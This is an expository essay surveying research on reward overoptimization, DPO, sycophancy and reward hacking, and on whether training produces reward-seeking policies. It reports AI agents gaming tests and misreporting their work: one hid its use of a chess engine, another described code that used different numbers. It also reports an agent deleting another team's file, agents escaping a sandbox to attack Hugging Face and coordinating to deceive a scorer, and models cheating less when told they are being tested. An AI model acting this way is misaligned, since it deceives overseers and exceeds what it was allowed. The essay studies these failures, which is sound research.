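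The shape of the curve is also evidence about the proxy's errors. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, more selection would always help, as in the example of the 100 programs. Quality fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers did not isolate this cause experimentally, and they warned that their curves may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies. The curves therefore can't be used to predict how much damage such a model could do.

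### Training without a separate reward model

In the most common alternative to this kind of training there is no separate reward model to exploit. It rests on a formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before training. (This β is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the curves above.) The best possible policy is then

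$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The reweighting multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer y to a prompt x by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a more drastic reweighting.

Suppose a learned reward model grades the programs in the date task. It correctly gives 1 to proper functions and 0 to failing ones, but it overrates hardcoded functions because they look tidy, and gives them 1.5. At the start of training, 30% of the policy's programs are proper functions and 2% are hardcoded ones.

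| Penalty strength β | Proper | Hardcoded | Failing | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 68% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 51% | 6% | 43% | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% | 1.45 |

As the penalty weakens, the share of working programs more than doubles and then collapses, while the proxy score keeps rising. At first, training mainly replaces failing programs, and most of the replacements work because the policy writes far more working programs than hardcoded ones. Once the failing programs are gone, training can raise the score further only by replacing working programs with hardcoded ones. This rise and fall occurs even though the calculation only multiplies probabilities by fixed factors.

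Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this expression into the loss normally used to train a reward model lets the developer train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Each step widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measured relative to the reference policy. In standard DPO, the policy writes no answers during training, so there are none to score.

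Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether quality still falls. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

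With all three methods, win rates again rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, most models were at their best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. This decline began before the models had seen any comparison twice, so memorizing repeated examples can't have caused it. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

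Rafailov and colleagues use a tiny example to explain how quality can fall even when nothing is being graded. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two conflicting comparisons. One person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely, and it places no constraint on the third. A policy that gives each of the first two a probability of 50% is therefore optimal, but so is one that always gives the third answer, which nobody judged. In a slightly larger artificial task, they showed that all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data. Real datasets cover a minute fraction of possible answers, so training could shift probability onto a great many answers that nobody judged.

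A DPO model does maximize a reward, as the original paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, suggests. But every policy is by construction ideal for its own implicit reward, because that reward, β log(π/π_ref), is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. If the reference policy writes a proper date function 30% of the time and the trained one 60% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the implicit reward for that function is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The same calculation works for a model with randomly scrambled weights, as long as every answer keeps some probability. So we can't explain why one DPO model writes worse summaries than another by saying that it maximizes its implicit reward.

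The implicit reward also predicts quality poorly. Rafailov and colleagues checked how often it ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

The objection is right that the training algorithm minimizes a loss on a limited set of comparisons, and that this loss is a proxy. That minimization is training pressure in the sense used here. A model trained this way could still have goals of its own. But true quality can rise and then fall without a grader for the policy to learn about or any feedback on the policy's outputs.

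### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments left a gap. Gao and colleagues found a neat relationship between overoptimization and the size of the proxy, but not between overoptimization and the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

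$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula takes the lower of two limits, one set by the optimization budget and the other by the data. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats is about enough to pick the best of e^K answers, which gives a limit of √(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so they can't help find anything better than the best of those. Optimizing beyond what the data supports brings no further gain and risks selecting for the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n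 means ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues used current models to test how peak gold scores depend on the amount of training data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any amount of selection. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57%. Adding comparisons therefore brings steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

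The exact form is less certain than the general shape. For the same proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. For the larger proxies, the square root's advantage was clearer when the labels were noise-free.

The 2026 paper tested its law using best-of-n and the exponential reweighting formula on 8,192 stored answers per prompt. The policy was a fixed model with 4 billion parameters in both cases, and the paper left policy training to future work. The law therefore describes the limits of selecting from a policy that isn't learning, and it may or may not hold for reinforcement learning.

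Within the model, the upper bound applies to every way of using the comparisons, so a policy that deliberately picks whatever the proxy rates highest faces the same ceiling as a blind selection rule. But the model assumes that someone chose the comparisons without knowing how good the answers were, and that the policy did not influence them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a policy that could influence its own graders.

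### The location of the error

KL divergence is a rough guide to danger, because the danger depends on whether optimization moves toward the proxy's errors. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which compares three ways to optimize a language model system: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. All three can exploit the same flaw, and Wahi argues that none of them requires the optimizer to represent it.

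For example, a policy might start with three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, the second of which the proxy wrongly gives a score of 1. Shifting the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the policy 0.28 nats from its starting point and makes the overrated output less than half as likely. Raising the second output from 33% to 40%, at the expense of the third, moves the policy only 0.013 nats but exploits the flaw more.

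Wahi also works through a case with five outputs, where the original policy has an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start. Even a narrow set of adjustments meant to resemble prompt changes then lowers it to 0.04. A strict limit on optimization protects against proxy errors on outputs that are rare under the original policy, but not on outputs the policy already produces most of the time.

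These are calculations on invented distributions, not experiments with language models. But the paper cites one case from production, in which an automatic process revised a prompt and a model judged the results. One revision raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. Nobody had trained the underlying model on that judge's scores.

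### Do larger policies exploit the proxy more?

If quality fell because the policy was skilled at exploiting the reward model's errors, a more capable policy should reduce quality further. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using proxies with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. They suggested that RLHF may amount to reweighting the original policy, as in the exponential formula, so that a larger model provides a better starting distribution.

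The comparison makes it unlikely that exploitation rises steeply between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters in that setup, but two sizes can't reveal a slow trend or a threshold above 6 billion. The researchers also considered both policies too weak for adversarial strategies, so the similarity between them is no evidence about a policy that could use one. The researchers described the experiment as brief and asked for more sizes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nevertheless cites it as one reason why a policy of 410 million parameters was adequate for its experiments.

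Part of the finding has held up at a much larger scale. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size. The improvement shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. But they did not measure the gap between proxy and true quality.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern match for the rest. The researchers trained policies to answer medical questions, and a language model graded each answer against a checklist. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the checklist items newly credited to the policy a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% for a policy with 7 billion parameters. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also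 started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. With a much better grader, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15% and 21%.

They also sorted the grader's mistakes into types, such as giving full credit when an answer covered only one of two required points. The mix of types barely changed during training, although the number of mistakes grew. That looks more like a policy repeating habits that happen to be rewarded than one finding new ways to exploit the grader. The evidence is modest, since a policy that aimed for a high score might also keep using methods that work.

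Other recent experiments did find effects of policy size, but in opposite directions. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a version of DPO. The policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, and a judge model picks the better one in each pair. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model provided the gold ratings. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the largest policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better.

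The early peak could mean that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues say their data cannot establish the mechanism. They located the peaks by training step, whereas the 2022 study located them by KL divergence. A larger policy might move further from its starting point in each step, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The gold ratings also have limits, since 94% of the sampled stories in one of the better-rated setups opened with the same line.

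Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger policies exploited the reward less. Their models had to either answer or refuse questions about images, under a crude reward that depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. The share of responses that a stronger model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But even the largest policy gave a worse response than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked the content of the answer lowered that figure to 26.4%.

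By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. The hacking rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. Visible hacking occurred only in models that showed, when probed directly, some ability to predict what their evaluator would accept.

The type of exploit may explain some of this disagreement. Refusing a question takes no skill, so a small model can do it as easily as a large one, and the large one has more to gain from answering properly. Finding a gap in a set of tests takes more skill. A larger model is better at both the task and the exploits, and the balance between the two probably depends on the grader.

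Even a clear increase with size would not show that larger policies aim at their reward. A more capable model will by chance write sophisticated exploits more often, just as it does sophisticated solutions, and training reinforces whichever score well.

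## How far do deployed models exploit the rewards they were trained on?

The experiments on overoptimization had a gold score to compare with the proxy, but companies that sell chatbots and coding agents have no such score for their products. To measure how far a deployed model exploits its reward, someone would need the scores its outputs earned, an independent judgment of the same outputs, and the total number of outputs examined.

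Reports can differ on whether exploitation has increased, depending on whether it is measured as a share of all programs or only of those that pass. At the start of training, the hardcoded programs in the date task make up 2% of all programs and about 6% of those that pass. If training doubles the share of both proper and hardcoded programs, the hardcoded ones rise to 4% of all programs but remain about 6% of those that pass.

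We can tell whether training made exploitation more common only by comparing the finished model's exploitation rate with its rate before training.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking. The site presents the incidents as unverified reports, and the counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many uses of the same agents went well.

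### Agreement as a way to score well

A model trained on human feedback has a simple way to score well without being right: it can agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date, for sycophancy, which means seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test, the user expressed doubt about the assistant's answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%. LLaMA 2's accuracy fell the most and GPT-4's the least.

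Such rates describe behavior but don't show that a reward caused it. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human comparison data. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

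Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behavior. If flattering answers win 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal ones, a standard reward model learns to score them higher by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, ideal RLHF would then multiply the odds of a flattering answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. A model that flattered users in 10% of its answers would now do so in about 55%. But if truthful answers had an equal advantage, the two effects would cancel wherever flattery required a false statement.

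Tests with a real reward model, the one used to train Claude 2, also gave mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against it, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used it to score answers under a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling then chose more truthful answers than with the ordinary prompt, so the reward model could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated.

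*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The pressure toward flattery therefore varies with the subject, the user and how people collected the comparisons, and a developer who looks only at the average could miss it.

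### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to making the full measurement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared people's verdicts with the correct answers before and after training policies with 7 billion parameters.

In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, the policy wrote programs. People in a pilot study often checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in a suite averaging 34 tests. Human verdicts correlated better with this crude reward (0.59) than with passing the whole suite (0.49).

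The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
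| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The last column covers only problems the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were.

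After training, the model's arguments more often relied on cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its faulty programs passed the judges' own tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

None of this required any intent to mislead, and training did not use the judges' verdicts. In the programming task, a program with an obvious fault tended to fail an easy test and earn no reward, while one with a subtle fault earned full reward. Training therefore made obvious faults rarer and left the subtle ones, which people are more likely to miss.

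Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on these policies. The policies may have had no intention to deceive, or a probe built for one kind of deception may fail on another. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can make people worse at judging a model's work. It didn't measure the size of the effect in current products, which have better rewards, or for judges who have more time.

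### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

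Adding a new reward signal can change which answer gets the higher total reward, even when the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, and user ratings score it 0.5 points higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. If they have 50%, it scores 0.10 higher, so training makes flattery more common even though the primary signal still penalizes it.

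The results of OpenAI's checks before release were mostly good. In small trials, real users seemed to like the new version. But the trials' measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, the reward and the trials will both overrate those answers. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, which was closer to an independent judgment, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trials. Its release process had no test specifically for sycophancy.

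OpenAI's account doesn't report how often the model gave sycophantic answers. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report the effect of removing one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy was due to user ratings. The episode is good evidence that a flawed mix of rewards can reach a major product, but it provides little evidence about the model's aims.

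### A habit that spread beyond its reward

A stranger case gives a better clue to a model's aims. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality users could select, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

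OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words, which nobody had intended.

The reward applied only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. Yet as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A proxy maximizer that knew when the reward applied would have had no reward to gain from mentioning goblins without the Nerdy prompt.

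Training pressure is a simpler explanation. The same parameters produce both Nerdy responses and other responses, so an update that makes a word more likely in one group can make it more likely in the other. Suppose an update triples the odds of "goblin" everywhere. If the word appeared in 30 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 of every 10,000 others, it would now appear in about 90 and 3, the same proportional increase, even though the reward covers only one group.

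This is evidence against a maximizer with an accurate representation of its reward. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking in general, because a policy that couldn't tell which reward applied might use creature words everywhere in case they were rewarded, especially if they weren't penalized in other settings.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

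OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and it doesn't say how much of the increase came from imitation and how much from reward. Fine-tuning by imitation gives the model no score to pursue, so a rewarded habit can pass to a later model even if developers have removed the original reward. A harmful habit could spread through either imitation or reward too, though developers would probably search harder for a dangerous one.

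### How often agents cheat on tests

When the reward comes from automatic tests, models usually exploit it through specification gaming, which means passing the tests without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this. Outsiders usually can't see those tasks or the models' scores on them, so they give finished models new tasks that contain shortcuts. This measures how models behave after training, and only indirectly how far they exploited their original rewards.

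Cheating is hard to identify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun using language models to monitor for reward hacking and similar behavior, but had no reliable labels for checking whether these monitors worked. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a collection of agent runs that people reviewed by hand. The collection includes spontaneous cheating, cheating that METR prompted, and honest runs for comparison, so the share of runs with cheating does not measure how often any model cheats.

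*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports how often 13 models used exploits in tasks with several steps. The models could skip a required check, infer an answer from nearby data, or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained base as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to that base, so the comparison suggests that this training made exploits more common. However, this is a single pair of models, and V3 had also gone through other training.

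Other tests found cheating in every model they examined. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used eight settings, some of them unrelated to coding, and found the highest rates in Grok 4. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. One bad run is enough to count a model as cheating, so the models' rates could still differ widely.

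In the newest figures, agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
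| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little. The gap between 4% and 63% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

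Its broad definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report. Reaching the goal in a bad way is a different failure from hardcoding the answers to a test, and the two could have different causes in training.

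The wording of a task can greatly change how often a model exploits it. In Hoang (2026), *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, GPT-6 Astra received a prompt saying that the test would evaluate its own ability to play chess. It used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of 5 games. Five games is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that much of the original 100% rate came from a loose reading of the instructions. Such a reading does less to excuse the model's failure to disclose the engine.

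Some agents have gone much further to beat a grader. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. These agents were searching for flaws in a proxy, unlike a model that only repeats a habit it was rewarded for. However, the scorer was part of a test, and the search alone doesn't show why the agents sought a high score.

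### Hacks that carry over to other tasks

Several studies suggest that learning some reward hacks makes a model more likely to use others, so developers may not be able to remove hacks one at a time. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on examples of mostly harmless hacks became more willing to use hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight. As with the reused goblin data, the models learned by imitating examples, so they did not need to discover that the hacks earned a reward. The paper cautions that the models may have recognized that they were in a test.

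Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, say research suggests that reward hacking may spread to deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research. This kind of evidence shows that learned hacks can have wider effects, but not how often they do in products.

It is also unclear how reward hacking would carry over from one task to others. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to represent its evaluator separately from the task, which would give it a general strategy for scoring well. Training might instead strengthen a broad habit of ignoring what the user intended, much as it made mentions of goblins more common outside the Nerdy personality. That habit would also carry over to new tasks, but it wouldn't involve knowledge of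 the evaluator.

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

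Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent choosing whatever it expected to pass would have had little reason to do this, so imitation probably explains part of the effect. But nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, so the label also mattered.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It is therefore risky to assume that agents in a large team will cheat at the same rate as an agent working alone.

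### Exploits that training never finds

Many graders have flaws that a model never exploits. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with two graders, one of them deliberately easy to fool. The gap between the graders' scores showed how much a model was exploiting the weaker one. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some versions let the model see feedback on its first attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for hacks.

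If training can strengthen only what a policy already does, it can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces. A rare exploit is unlikely to turn up in a small sample, so a small experiment can miss one that a large company's training would find.

The result also counts against the idea that these policies began as proxy maximizers. They hacked more when EleutherAI told them to look for exploits, so they had some of the ability needed to hack but mostly did not use it without that instruction. The most capable current models may be different, since they detect more flaws and have been through much more reinforcement learning.

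A low rate of cheating could have several causes. Developers may have improved their rewards so that cheating no longer scores well, as OpenAI tried to do when it removed the signal that favored goblins. The model may never have come across the exploits in training, or the test tasks may be easy enough to finish honestly. Thaman found that some models with rates near zero cheated more when the tasks became harder.

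The remaining possibility is that the cheating has become harder to see. Developers can penalize hacks that a monitor catches during training, but Hu and colleagues warn that this may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The recorded rate of hacking would then fall more than the actual rate.

Early evidence suggests that some models take shortcuts less often when told they are being tested, so a low rate on a recognizable test may not apply to ordinary use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

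On peralice's own tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models the same rate of 4.1%. When peralice first read the Fable 5.2 runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because the model described honest solutions. On closer reading, the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used. A reviewer who relied on the model's own account would have recorded those runs as honest. The results are very tentative, according to peralice.

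## Does rewarding a proxy produce a policy that aims at the proxy?

A policy can exploit its reward without aiming at it, so the exploits of deployed models don't show that training produces proxy maximizers. People who expect proxy maximizers usually argue that training strengthens whatever earns a high reward and weakens the rest. Since a policy that tries to get reward should earn more of it than one that doesn't, they conclude that enough training should produce a policy that tries to get reward.

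### Evolution as a counterexample

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls the inference from rewarding a proxy to producing a policy that aims at it "locally invalid", meaning that the step fails even if the conclusion is true. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an animal passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Humans evolved under that selection, yet they use contraception. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

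Evolution doesn't need to resemble AI training to serve as a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that an inference is invalid. But people also use evolution to argue that an AI will not share the goal its developers train it toward, just as humans don't aim at genetic fitness, and that argument does depend on the resemblance. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, rejects the argument as beyond repair but partly agrees with its conclusion. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like breeding animals, because developers choose the environments. A difference that matters more for reward-seeking is that language models have read about reward, whereas until very recently no human had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly strengthen a desire for it.

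Turner replies more concretely that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose the test program in the date task prints "passed" whenever it records a reward of 1. One policy might aim at the reward, another at passing the tests, and a third at making the word "passed" appear. All three would write the same programs and receive the same updates, so training would not favor the policy that aims at reward.

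This tie holds only if the reward has no errors. If one of the five tests expects the wrong weekday, a policy that aims to write correct date functions will fail that test, and a policy that aims at reward will pass it. Suppose that 1 attempt in 16 starts with reasoning about the grader and the rest start with reasoning about the task, and that each round of training multiplies each group's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If both groups succeed equally often, the ratio stays at 1 to 15. If reasoning about the grader succeeds 90% of the time and reasoning about the task 60%, reasoning about the grader becomes more common after seven rounds. Even with the faulty test, a policy that aims to pass every test, right or wrong, earns as much reward as one that aims at reward.

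Turner's reply therefore shows that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't show that reward-seekers are unlikely. He writes that the selection argument would be too weak to establish its conclusion even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers. Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, later added that reward-seeking is fully compatible with the essay's main point and that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Turner recalls hearing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio present the invalid version of the argument at a workshop, though Bengio seemed to soften the claim when questioned.

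### Turner's reasons for doubting that reward-seekers will emerge

Turner argues that reward optimizers are unlikely because of how reinforcement works. Someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking about seeing friends and about how close the restaurant is. When the pizza tastes good, the brain strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen the pursuit of reward only if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. The most direct way to become a reward optimizer is therefore to already be making some decisions for the sake of reward.

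He also argues that an agent with other goals would avoid becoming one. Suppose training has produced a robot that cares about putting trash away, and the robot learns that pressing a certain button triggers its reward. It could foresee that pressing the button would reinforce doing so, and that it would then put away less trash. It would therefore have a reason not to press it.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require far more exploration than real training allows. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

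### Policies that plan

Turner's claim doesn't cover planners, and critics object that these are the systems most likely to aim at reward. Planning can separate reward from the things that usually accompany it. For example, capturing pieces usually helps to win at chess, but a program that searches for the most certain win will give up pieces to get it.

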